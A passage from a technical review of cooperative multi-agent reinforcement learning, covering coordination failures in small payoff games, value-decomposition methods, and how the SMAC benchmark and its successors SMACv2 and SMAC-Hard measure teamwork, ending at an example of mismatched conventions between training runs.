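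Comparisons between the two bodies of work can also easily mislead. Wizard of Wor is one of the 57 games on which Agent57 beat the human reference, and one of the two on which Ape-X DQN in self-play did worse than random. Adding a second player may explain some of the drop, but so may the different algorithms, Agent57's 100 billion frames of experience, and the two-player evaluation, which Black and colleagues ran against a random opponent under a different reward.

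Tampuu and colleagues' rule for choosing Pong gives the fairer comparison, because they first established that the same algorithm could play the game alone. Entombed also has a single-player mode. Running one agent through its maze, with the same image network and the same 5 million steps, would show how much of the teams' failure is due to playing as a team.

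## A three-by-three payoff game that independent learners get wrong

The teams' failure at Entombed had several possible causes. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied the climbing game, which has only one of them, the need to coordinate. Over many rounds, two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the same reward. The agents have nothing to observe or remember, and rewards are immediate.

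| | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best the pair can do is to play action 1 together and earn 11 every round.

### How the pair climbs to 7 and stops

An independent learner keeps one value for each of its own actions and moves that value towards the average reward the action has brought. Early in training both agents explore, so each faces a partner that picks its three actions about equally often.

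| Action | Average reward for A | Average reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33 | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33 |
| 2 | (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.67 | (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67 |
| 3 | (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.67 | (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67 |

Action 3 looks best to both agents, so they settle on it and get 5. With A mostly playing 3, B finds through exploration that action 2 would give 6, and switches. A then finds that its own action 2 would give 7, and switches too. They stop there because if either agent tries action 1 alone, the team gets −30. Even if A started to mix action 1 into its play of action 2, action 1 would become B's better choice only once A played it more than 47% of the time, which is far more often than occasional exploration would play it.

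Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed there. The switches were slow because exploration faded during training and each agent needed a lot of new evidence to outweigh its old experience. Claus and Boutilier also proved that, if exploration fades suitably and each agent keeps sampling all its actions, such learners almost surely end up in an equilibrium, a pair of actions that neither agent can improve on by changing alone. But the 7 and the 11 are both equilibria, and the theorem does not guarantee that the learners reach the 11.

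A single learner that chooses both actions avoids this problem because it treats the nine pairs as nine actions. Once it has tried them all, it has seen the 11 and has no reason to play anything else. The table and the learning rule are the same in both cases. The two learners fail because they choose separately, and each judges its actions by what the other happens to be doing.

Better information about the payoffs does not solve this problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed each other's actions and learned a value for every pair of actions. These agents can learn that the pair (1, 1) has a payoff of 11, but each still chooses its own action by weighting the nine values by how often its partner has played each action. This gives nearly the same average that an independent learner computes, and these agents performed similarly to independent learners.

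The failure comes from the learning method rather than the benchmark, since anyone can read the best score off the table. A method that reliably finds the 11 would confirm this.

### Learners that forgive their partners

Most of the −30s in early training come from a partner's random moves, so they are poor evidence of what the pair could achieve together. Distributed Q-learning therefore keeps only the highest reward each action has received. In the climbing game, A's values for its three actions become 11, 7 and 6, and B's become 11, 7 and 5, so both agents choose action 1.

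*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, a survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), compared this method with several others and also used Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. The game pays 10 if both agents play 1 or both play 3, 2 if both play 2, a penalty k if one plays 1 and the other 3, and nothing otherwise. With k at −100, the three actions average −30, 0.67 and −30 against a random partner, so the safe action 2 looks best, as it does whenever k is below −8. The game also has two best outcomes, and optimistic agents value actions 1 and 3 equally at 10. Distributed Q-learning breaks the tie by keeping the action that last raised the estimate.

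The table gives the share of 500 training runs in which each method found the best pair. A dash marks combinations that Matignon and colleagues did not test.

| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing, partly random rewards | Climbing, fully random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| WoLF-PHC | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
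| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The 97% success rate for ordinary independent Q-learning depended on carefully choosing how fast exploration decreased. When Matignon and colleagues varied that one setting, success in the penalty game ranged from 0% to 97%.

Plain optimism fails when rewards are random. Suppose the pair (2, 2) pays 14 or 0 with equal chance, so its average is still 7. An optimistic agent keeps 14 as its value for action 2 and ranks it above action 1. It never corrects this because it cannot tell an unlucky draw from a partner's mistake. This explains the fall from 100% to 7% when Matignon and colleagues made some rewards random.

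Hysteretic Q-learning gives low results less weight without ignoring them, by using a larger learning rate when a result raises the estimate than when it lowers it. With the rates Matignon and colleagues used, 0.1 and 0.01, B's values against a randomly playing partner settle near 6.7 for action 1, 4.8 for action 2 and 4.2 for action 3, which is the right order. If the reward for the pair (2, 2) is either 14 or 0, the value of action 2 rises to about 6.1. The order is still right, but the margin is small enough that chance can reverse it in some runs. Recursive FMQ adjusts its optimism to the game. It keeps both an average and a best reward for each action, and gives more weight to the best reward if it occurs often. It works only in games with a single state.

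Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. Each state and action has a "temperature" T, which starts high and falls with every visit, and the agent ignores a disappointing result with probability

1 − e^(−K·T)

where K is a constant. With K = 2, the agent ignores about 86% of disappointing results at T = 1 and about 18% at T = 0.1. It forgives its partner while both are exploring and learns true averages later.

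Palmer and Bloembergen (2018), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to deep Q-networks. The agent stores each experience in its replay buffer along with the leniency that applied at the time. They tested the method in a grid world where two agents had to pick up an item together, one on each side, and carry it to one of two drop zones. The first zone always paid 0.8. The second paid 1 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, an average of 0.76, so an over-optimistic pair would prefer the wrong zone. Over 40 runs, hysteretic networks settled on the better zone 42.5% of the time. Lenient networks did so in 75% of runs with ordinary exploration, and in all 40 when the temperature also governed exploration and the settings were well chosen. Poorer settings gave much lower rates, so leniency replaces one tuning problem with another. In preliminary trials with a replay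 buffer that favors some experiences over others, the lenient agents consistently chose the wrong zone.

### Splitting one team value among the agents

Value decomposition takes a different approach and trains all the agents on one estimate for the team. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced its simplest form, known as VDN. Training runs as follows:

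1. Each agent's network takes that agent's own history and outputs a value for each of its actions.
2. The program adds up the values of the actions the agents actually chose. The sum is the team's Q-value.
3. It compares this sum with the team's reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action, as in ordinary Q-learning.
4. It passes the error back through the addition, so that every agent's network changes.

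After training, each agent picks its own highest-valued action. A sum is largest when each of its parts is largest, so the agents together choose the same joint action a central controller would choose from the same values.

Sunehag and colleagues designed VDN partly because a central controller, which easily solves the climbing game, consistently failed on their larger two-player maze tasks. It tended to produce a "lazy agent". After one agent learned something useful, the other agent's exploration got in its way and lowered the team's reward, so the controller learned to keep the second agent idle. They compare this to a football team rewarded for goals, in which the weaker striker's shots are worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting. They recommend combining VDN with shared network weights, which push the agents towards the same behavior and so make it harder for one to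 stay idle.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe QMIX in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. QMIX replaces the addition with a small neural network called the mixing network. Its weights depend on the full state, which is available only in training, so QMIX can represent more complicated relationships than a sum. The weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. This condition, called monotonicity, is enough to make the agents' separate choices agree with the best joint choice.

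Neither method can represent the climbing game. In VDN, A's advantage from playing 1 instead of 2 must be the same whatever B does. In the table it is 41 points when B plays 1 (11 against −30) and −37 when B plays 2 (−30 against 7). QMIX allows the size of the advantage to vary with B's action, but not its sign. If A's network gives action 1 a higher value than action 2, the mixed value must be at least as high for 1 as for 2 whatever B does, but in the table A's better action depends on what B plays.

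If all nine pairs appear equally often in training, VDN's closest sum gives about 8.8 to the pair (3, 3), which pays 5, and about −9.2 to (1, 1), which pays 11. Each agent then picks action 3, as the independent learners did at the start. A monotonic mixture could give (1, 1) the highest value, but only by making larger errors on the other pairs, and training minimises the total error. Rashid and colleagues cite later work by Mahajan and others showing that the monotonic restriction can keep QMIX from the best policy, and that more random exploration makes the problem worse. QTRAN, a later method, can represent far more payoff tables, but its training objective is hard to optimise, and it did poorly on complex tasks such as StarCraft battles, where QMIX did well.

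### Deep algorithms on the same tables

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues ran nine deep algorithms on both games in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). An episode lasted 25 rounds, so perfect play in the climbing game earns 275, and settling on the payoff of 7 earns 175. Each figure below is an average over five runs, in which the agents either shared one network or each had their own.

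| Algorithm | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 195 | 150 |
| COMA | 185 | 195 |
| VDN | 175 | 150 |
| QMIX | 175 | 155 |
| IPPO, MAPPO, IA2C and MAA2C | 175 | 175 |
| MADDPG | 170 | 170 |

No algorithm found the best pair of actions reliably. Independent Q-learning's score of 195, with its reported spread, is consistent with two runs that reached 11 per round, one that stopped at 7 and two that stopped at 5. The figures for VDN and QMIX with a shared network are consistent with one successful run in five. IPPO and MAPPO had identical scores. MAPPO's shared information adds nothing in this game because every agent already sees everything.

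In the penalty game, all nine algorithms earned the full 250 when k was 0. When k was −25 or below and the agents shared a network, all nine ended at about 50, the score for always taking the safe payoff of 2. A few runs with separate networks did better when k was −25, two of five for MAA2C and one of five each for IPPO and MAPPO. The algorithms had either 250,000 or 2.5 million rounds to learn a game with nine outcomes, so too little training can't explain the failures.

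Papoudakis and colleagues included no optimistic or lenient learners. Distributed Q-learning, a method from 2000 that needs no neural network, solves the ordinary climbing game every time. Agents that learn separately can therefore solve the game, and the nine deep algorithms lacked something that the older method has.

### Identical agents that must act differently

In the climbing game, the agents do best by choosing the same action. Parameter sharing makes that easy, as it would for the two robots in the corridor, which pass safely if they both follow one rule. Parameter sharing causes trouble when agents need to act differently. In the XOR game, two agents each choose between two actions and earn 1 only if their choices differ. If both run the same network on the same input, they have the same action probabilities. When each takes its most probable action, they always match and earn 0.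 When each chooses independently at random, with probability p for the first action, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5.

More training cannot help, because no setting of the shared network does better. The usual input that identifies the acting agent avoids the problem, and Papoudakis and colleagues included it. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) proved that when agents without such labels draw random numbers and share them, their best chance of choosing different actions equals the chance that all the numbers differ. With three random bits each, two agents draw different numbers 87.5% of the time.

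The method builds this into the network. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. The agent with the highest number ignores all its teammates, and each of the others considers only teammates with higher numbers. The agents still share one network but use it differently.

| Method | Two agents, two actions | Three agents, three actions |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX, most probable action | 0 | 0 |
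| MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX, random choice from the policy | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Random ranking, either way of choosing | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, the scores fell back to those of the ordinary methods, so randomness alone was not enough. A multi-agent transformer also scored 1.0 in both games. Its agents choose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices, but their order must be fixed beforehand.

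The ranking method has limits even in this tiny game. With five agents and five actions, a random team earns a reward less than 4% of the time, and training did not converge. Agents trained as a pair with three actions scored 0 when a third joined them. In a food-collecting task, the network did about as well without the ranking, because the agents stood in different places and so received different inputs. Symmetry between agents is therefore a serious obstacle only where the environment does nothing to tell them apart. (Agents from separate training runs have a further problem, since they may have settled on different conventions.)

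### Does so small a game say anything about large ones?

Few practical problems are as small as the climbing game, and methods that do well on it do not always do well on larger tasks. In one larger task that Matignon and colleagues tested, two predators had to catch a prey on a 10-by-10 grid, with a penalty for attacking without support. WoLF-PHC, a method that changes its policy slowly when it is doing well and quickly when it is not, was among the best, with around 40 captures per trial. It had never solved the climbing game. Distributed Q-learning, which was perfect on the climbing game, made about 25 captures. When four predators with blurred vision hunted together, distributed Q-learning failed to coordinate, while ordinary independent Q-learning eventually learned to make captures. The larger tasks contained randomness, which plain optimism handles badly.

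In the same study by Papoudakis and colleagues, several of the deep algorithms that failed the climbing game, including IA2C and MAA2C, collected all the food in some of the grid-world tasks. A low score on the climbing game therefore does not show that an algorithm will generally fail on multi-agent tasks.

Matignon and colleagues reply that difficulty depends more on how strongly the agents interact than on how many there are. In one of their tasks, 270 agents each controlled a small part of a surface that moves an object, but at most 16 could affect the object at any moment. After 300 trials, independent Q-learning had cut the time to reach the goal to about 20 steps, compared with a best possible time of about three. In the climbing game, every choice by one agent changes what the other's choice is worth. Small games like this are useful for studying interactions that may occur between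 a few agents in a much larger system.

They also showed the same failure in a game with several states. One agent's first move leads either to a safe reward of 7 or to a state where the agents get a higher reward if their actions match and a penalty if they don't. With the penalty at −100, independent Q-learning got the higher reward in 6% of runs, while distributed and hysteretic Q-learning got it in every run. With no penalty, independent Q-learning also got it every time. Palmer and Bloembergen's drop zones caused a related failure in agents that learned from images over thousands of steps.

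An independent learner is therefore at risk in a game of any size where attempting the best joint plan alone earns a low payoff and attempting a safer plan alone does not. Scores on a larger benchmark reveal this weakness only if the benchmark includes such a choice.

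## The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and its replacement

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is probably the most popular benchmark for cooperative agents. It consists of short battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues wrote in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) that most papers on cooperative learning used one-off toy problems, which made real progress hard to measure. They wanted a common standard like the one Atari games had given single-agent research.

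### One agent per soldier

SMAC leaves out StarCraft's economy and tests only combat. A separate agent controls each unit in one army, and the game's built-in script controls the other army. The 14 scenarios have from 2 to 27 agents, and each fixes both sides' unit types and starting positions.

An agent sees the position, type and health of units within a distance of nine. It can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can attack only enemies within a distance of six, so it has to move before it can fire. At each step it moves in one of four directions, stops, or attacks a particular enemy. During training the algorithm may also use the full state of the battle, which makes SMAC a natural test for CTDE.

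The team earns reward for the damage it deals, with a bonus of 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled to a maximum of about 20. Researchers compare algorithms by win rate, the share of test battles in which the team kills every enemy before time runs out.

Samvelyan and colleagues chose scenarios that call for particular tactics. In most battles, units do better when they focus fire, with several attacking the same enemy until it dies. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, can beat five Zealots, which fight hand to hand, only by "kiting" them, drawing them into a chase and shooting them one by one. In the Corridor scenario, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings can't attack from all sides.

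The first results on SMAC looked like a clear success for algorithms designed for teams. QMIX won at least 97% of battles in each of the five easiest scenarios, while independent Q-learning won 10% in one of these, where each side has 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots, and 21% in another. In the five hardest scenarios, independent Q-learning never won, while QMIX won 69% of battles in one, 49% in another and at most 3% in the other three. A hand-written rule that sent the whole team against the nearest enemy won no battles in nine of the 14 scenarios, which Samvelyan and colleagues took as a sign that SMAC needs more than simple focused fire.

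Later methods of this kind did even better. RODE, which gives agents different roles, won 97% of games in two of the hardest scenarios, 78% with 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots, and 66% in Corridor.

### Plain methods catch up

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) tested a much simpler method, IPPO, on the same maps. In IPPO, each agent's critic sees only what that agent sees. The agents shared their networks but used no other central information. After 10 million steps, IPPO won 90% of battles in which 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots face 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots, 80% in Corridor and 60% with the Hydralisks, clearly beating QMIX in all three.

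They traced the result to PPO's clipping rule, which limits how far a policy can move in one update. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one and, with the setting they used, gives the policy no incentive to push this ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If an action with probability 0.5 turned out well, raising its probability past 0.6 brings no further gain. Each agent's partners then change only a little at a time, which may reduce the non-stationarity that makes independent learning difficult. When they removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, the method did poorly on all six maps they tried. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore the scores, so slower learning alone doesn't explain the benefit.

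Replacing the local critics with critics that saw the full state substantially worsened performance on several hard maps. This was surprising, because the main appeal of centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) is the extra information available during training.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) considered the earlier IPPO results worse than QMIX's overall and ran a broader comparison on 23 SMAC maps. They trained each method for up to 10 million steps, with six runs per map, and searched as widely for good QMIX settings as for good PPO settings. The table compares their median win rates (%) with the first results from 2019.

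| Battle | Independent Q-learning, 2019 | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, 2021 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 10 | 97 | 88 | 97 | 97 |
| 5 Marines v 6 | 49 | 70 | 76 | 88 | 89 |
| 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings | 7 | 58 | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| MMM2 (10 mixed units v 12) | 0 | 69 | 88 | 87 | 91 |
| 27 Marines v 30 | 0 | 49 | 39 | 70 | 94 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | 0 | 2 | 83 | 83 | 84 |
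| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 0 | 3 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 84 | 98 | 100 |

QMIX went from 1% to 84% in Corridor without any change to its central idea. Its low score in 2019 therefore came from its settings or the length of training, not from the way it combines the agents' values. IPPO and MAPPO scored about the same almost everywhere, except with 27 Marines. Some averages come from runs with very different results, such as IPPO's with the Hydralisks, where the standard deviation was 33 percentage points.

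MAPPO's high scores depended on details that often get little attention. Yu and colleagues identified five:

- They rescaled the critic's targets by a running average and standard deviation, because returns change a lot during training.
- They gave the critic both the global state and the agent's own observation.
- They trained on each batch of experience for at most 10 passes on hard maps and avoided splitting it into smaller parts. With four parts, MAPPO failed on every map they selected for that test.
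- They kept the clipping range below 0.2, a common value for single agents.
- They used large batches.

When training single robots, researchers commonly split a batch into 32 or 64 parts and reuse it tens of times. With those settings, PPO would have looked like a poor algorithm for teams. Yu and colleagues suspect that heavy reuse changes the agents' policies too much between rounds, which makes learning less stable. The multi-agent setting therefore affected how PPO should be run, even though the algorithm needed no new components.

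The second item may also explain why central information hurt in the earlier study by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. SMAC's global state leaves out details such as which agent is acting and which enemies it can attack. A critic that received only this state did worse on the harder maps than one that also received the agent's own view. The earlier result may therefore be due to a badly chosen input rather than a drawback of central information.

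Neither study shows that teams can generally do without special algorithms. IPPO and MAPPO both end up with a reward of 7 in the climbing game, where the best possible reward is 11. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues confirmed that IPPO can fail in this way in a small hunting game that penalizes uncoordinated attacks, and concluded that the SMAC maps don't contain this problem. They suggest that a battle breaks one difficult joint decision into a sequence of easier ones. If one Marine starts shooting at an enemy, for example, the others can see this and join in a moment later, and the delay does little harm. They asked the field to reconsider whether the problem matters in practice, but results on SMAC can't settle that if its maps don't contain the problem.

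### Policies that see only the clock

By 2022 win rates on most SMAC maps were close to 100%, so better algorithms had little room to show an advantage. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) looked for a more basic fault in the benchmark. If a battle always starts the same way and each joint action always has the same result, some fixed sequence of actions is as good as any policy. A team could then win without looking at the battlefield, much as the Brute did in Atari games.

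"SMACv2: An Improved Benchmark for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compares two versions each of MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop version received the usual observations plus the time step, while the open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's number. During training, the critic or mixing network still had the full state. Open-loop QMIX was trained only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

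| Result of the open-loop test | Battles |
|---|---|
| Open-loop MAPPO equalled normal MAPPO | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side; the same with a Colossus added; 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings on each side |
| Open-loop MAPPO won often, but well behind normal MAPPO | 8 Marines v 9; 27 Marines v 30 |
| Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, but open-loop QMIX did well | 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings |
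| Neither open-loop method learned a good policy | 5 Marines v 6; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v 3 and 6; 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots; Corridor |

Open-loop QMIX also did well on MMM2. Across all the maps, the open-loop policies did significantly worse than the normal ones, but they failed completely on only four.

The open-loop agents had some information about where their enemies were. According to an appendix in the preprint, *SMACv2* (2022), they still received SMAC's list of currently available actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only if that enemy is in range. This could have helped them, but it can't explain the whole result, because agents with the same limited input failed on every map once the armies and starting positions varied.

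In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues tested how much the values learned by QMIX depend on the observations. They trained three QMIX teams per map, recorded their battles, and trained a new network to reproduce the teams' Q-values from recordings with some features hidden. With every feature hidden, the new network could use little more than the time step.

| Battle | Error with all features hidden | Error with nothing hidden |
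|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| 27 Marines v 30 | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Corridor | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v 3 and 6 | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 12% | 5.2% |
| 5 Marines v 6 | 21% | 14% |

With everything hidden, the error relative to the average Q-value stayed below 10% in all but two of the maps Ellis and colleagues tested. They conclude that on many maps agents can largely repeat one sequence of actions without adapting to what happens.

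The regression is weaker evidence for this than the open-loop policies. The remaining reward falls as a battle goes on, so the time step would predict Q-values fairly well even if the agents watched their enemies closely. An error of 8% may also be larger than the difference in value between a good action and a bad one. In Corridor, the time step predicted Q-values well, yet no open-loop policy learned to win.

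Ellis and colleagues also argue that SMAC has little meaningful partial observability. They call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something relevant to another agent's present or future actions that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observation. Without this, a task is not truly decentralised, since each agent can work out what it needs to know alone. The extreme hardness of Dec-POMDPs depends on this kind of private information. In SMAC, an agent sees farther than it can shoot and the armies start close together, so an agent usually sees the enemies it should attack.

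### Random armies and hidden enemies

Unlike SMAC, SMACv2 draws each army's units at random from three unit types of one race, with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. It also randomises the starting positions, either placing the two armies as mirror images on opposite sides or surrounding the agents with enemies. It replaces SMAC's fixed sight and attack ranges with those each unit has in StarCraft II. It has 15 scenarios, five for each race: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11, and 20 against 23.

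Ellis and colleagues trained the value-based methods QMIX and QPLEX, along with MAPPO, IPPO, and an open-loop version of MAPPO, for 10 million steps and reported learning curves. The open-loop policy did not learn to win on any map. The other algorithms won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal and very few when the enemy had more units, especially with 20 units against 23. QMIX was generally ahead of MAPPO, though MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so central information again added little.

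Ellis and colleagues next tested MAPPO in the 5-against-5 battles with the changes switched off one at a time. Without random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of battles. Using one main unit type instead of a mixture also made many battles much easier, while the new ranges had only a small effect. A network without memory did significantly worse than one with memory but still learned reasonable policies. They conclude that the main difficulty is coping with many different battles. A single player controlling the whole army would also find this difficult, so lower scores on SMACv2 are not by themselves evidence of poor teamwork.

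SMACv2 adds the extended partial observability challenge to test private information directly. The first agent to spot an enemy sees it normally. Each teammate then has a probability p of being able to see that enemy too; otherwise, the enemy stays invisible to that teammate even at close range. If the first agent dies, the next one to come within range takes its place, and a new random draw decides which of the others can see the enemy. The recommended setting is p = 0, so only one agent at a time can see each enemy. The challenge also removes the list of available actions, because results at p = 0 and p = 1 differed little when agents had it. Six agents fight five enemies, which keeps the basic fight manageable.

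QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several of these battles with p = 1, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates with p = 0 and did about as badly with p = 0.5. Only the visibility of enemies changed, so the drop must come from the missing information. It is less clear how much of the drop a better algorithm could recover. The agents cannot send messages and can share what they see only through their movements and attacks, so even the best possible team might win less often than one that sees everything.

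This challenge is separate from the ordinary SMACv2 maps, where most of the scores people quote come from. In 2026 Tessera and colleagues examined whether similar maps, in both the old and the redesigned style, require agents to coordinate on private information.

### Scores on SMACv2 since its release

New methods have raised scores on SMACv2 without solving it. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) uses a critic that estimates how the team would have done if one agent, a group of closely linked agents, or the whole team had acted differently, and combines the three comparisons. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on both versions of SMAC, with larger gains on harder tasks.

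*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), by contrast, compares IPPO and MAPPO with a method that trains agents to reach a goal, and no method was best throughout. MAPPO finished ahead in SMACv2 battles with 5 agents, and the goal-reaching method finished ahead in battles with 10. The same experiments show how much SMAC's detailed reward helps. When the reward was sparse, IPPO won no battles on three of the old maps, including the one with three Marines on each side, which it had solved perfectly in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

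*MAGIC* (2026) introduces a method based on how agents influence one another. With five Protoss units on each side, the method won 66.5% of SMACv2 battles, against 52.4% for the next best method, 47.5% for MAPPO and 36.8% for QMIX. That is a large gain on one map, but the method still failed to win a third of the battles.

The comparison with older algorithms is less reliable because their scores vary so much between papers. MAPPO's win rate in Corridor was 55% in the tests for *MAGIC* and 100% in those by Yu and colleagues. QMIX's win rate with 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots was 3% in 2019, 9% in 2021 and 59% in 2026. Such differences between runs of nominally the same algorithm are larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods.

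### Replacing the enemy's script

SMACv2 varies the armies but keeps the enemy's behavior. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SMAC-Hard* that agents can also overfit to that behavior. The standard script orders every enemy unit to march to the agents' starting point and attack whatever comes near. Sometimes enemies arrive, find nobody and get stuck there, so a team can hide at first and then pick them off one at a time. Deng and colleagues report that many algorithms win this way with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots. That battle is one of the four where open-loop policies failed, so even a policy that reacts to what it sees may be winning by exploiting the script.

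The first experiment pitted 10 Marines against 11 that followed one of two simple scripts, attacking either the nearest agent or the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO learned to beat each script on its own almost every time within 2 million steps, but their win rates fell to 37% and 39% when the script was chosen at random. Agents then had to work out which script they faced, because the right response differs between them. A wounded Marine should retreat from enemies that attack the nearest agent, but it should draw the fire of enemies that attack the weakest so that its teammates can shoot freely.

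SMAC-Hard builds on this result. Its enemies choose at random among several scripts, which Deng and colleagues wrote with the help of language models. They tested agents trained against these varied scripts and agents trained on ordinary SMAC, which then faced scripts not used in their training. The table shows MAPPO's win rates in per cent. The first column comes from earlier tests by Yu and colleagues, and the other two from Deng and colleagues.

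| Battle | Ordinary SMAC | Trained and tested on varied scripts | Trained on ordinary SMAC, tested on varied scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | 100 | 94 | 54 |
| 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings | 100 | 97 | 34 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 100 | 87 | 12 |
| 10 Marines v 11 | 97 | 57 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 91 | 19 | 0 |
| Corridor | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 Marines v 1 Zealot | 100 | 0 | 0 |

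In the third test, all four algorithms won no battles on 12 of the 23 maps. Results were better when Stalkers fought Zealots. Against Zealots running scripts it had not trained against, QMIX won 34% of battles with three Zealots, 75% with four and 53% with five. Deng and colleagues explain that in training, a team can beat three Zealots running the ordinary script by simple aggression, but must learn kiting to beat more of them, and kiting also works against other scripts.

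The last row of the table is harder to interpret. On ordinary SMAC, the two Marines take turns shooting, and the Zealot keeps turning from one to the other. In SMAC-Hard, the Zealot chases one Marine, which has to keep running while its partner shoots. Deng and colleagues think this task requires very precise control, but since none of the five algorithms they trained ever won, the result doesn't show whether the Marines can win.

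### Were the old successes real?

These results may mean that the old high scores were partly an artefact of the test. The strongest evidence is the black-box results, in which policies that had won nearly every battle won none when the enemy behaved differently. They had learned to beat one script, and testing them against that same script could not show this.

The other reading is that the algorithms were sound and the test was easy. An open-loop policy's success proves that a map can be won without looking, but not that normal agents ignored what they saw. DQN, for example, reacted to the screen even in games where the Brute scored well by replaying moves. MAPPO can also learn to react when a task requires it. It won between 84% and 100% of the time on the four maps where no open-loop policy succeeded, and when the training battles varied, it learned to win 94% of fights against five Zealots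 with changing scripts.

The two readings are largely compatible. Most of the algorithms learned what their training battles rewarded, and SMAC's battles rewarded little beyond a good plan for one situation, so the benchmark is mainly responsible for making the algorithms' teamwork look better than it was. The low scores on SMACv2 and SMAC-Hard reflect a real shortcoming of the algorithms, but mostly a difficulty generalising across armies, positions and enemies, which single-agent learners share. Neither benchmark tests a single controller that commands every unit with full information. If such a controller also won only about half of the evenly matched SMACv2 battles, dividing the army among several learners would not be the main obstacle.

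The case for plain algorithms has the same limit. IPPO's success shows that agents can win these battles without central information, and its near tie with MAPPO on SMACv2 shows the same for varied battles. But among the StarCraft tests, only the extended partial observability challenge deliberately gives each agent information its teammates need. Both QMIX, designed for teams, and MAPPO, adapted from a single-agent method, did badly on it.

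## Hanabi and Overcooked with a partner from another training run

In the StarCraft tests, all the soldiers in a team came from the same training run. An agent that has to work with people, or with agents from another laboratory, may have partners it didn't train with. Researchers study this problem mostly in two cooperative games, the card game Hanabi and a kitchen game based on the video game Overcooked. In both, standard algorithms train teams that score highly together, but their members often do badly with a partner from another run. The main cause in Hanabi is that each team invents private signals, while in Overcooked it is mostly that an unfamiliar partner leads the agent into situations it has never practised.

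### Two runs that settle on opposite conventions

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-round game to show how private signals cause problems. Alice and Bob each choose one of three actions at the same time and share the payoff.

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
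| Alice plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alice plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher runs the same learning algorithm twice. In run A both players settle on action 1, and in run B both settle on action 2. Each pair scores 2, the maximum for the game. But if Alice from run A meets Bob from run B, Alice plays 1, Bob plays 2, and they score −2.

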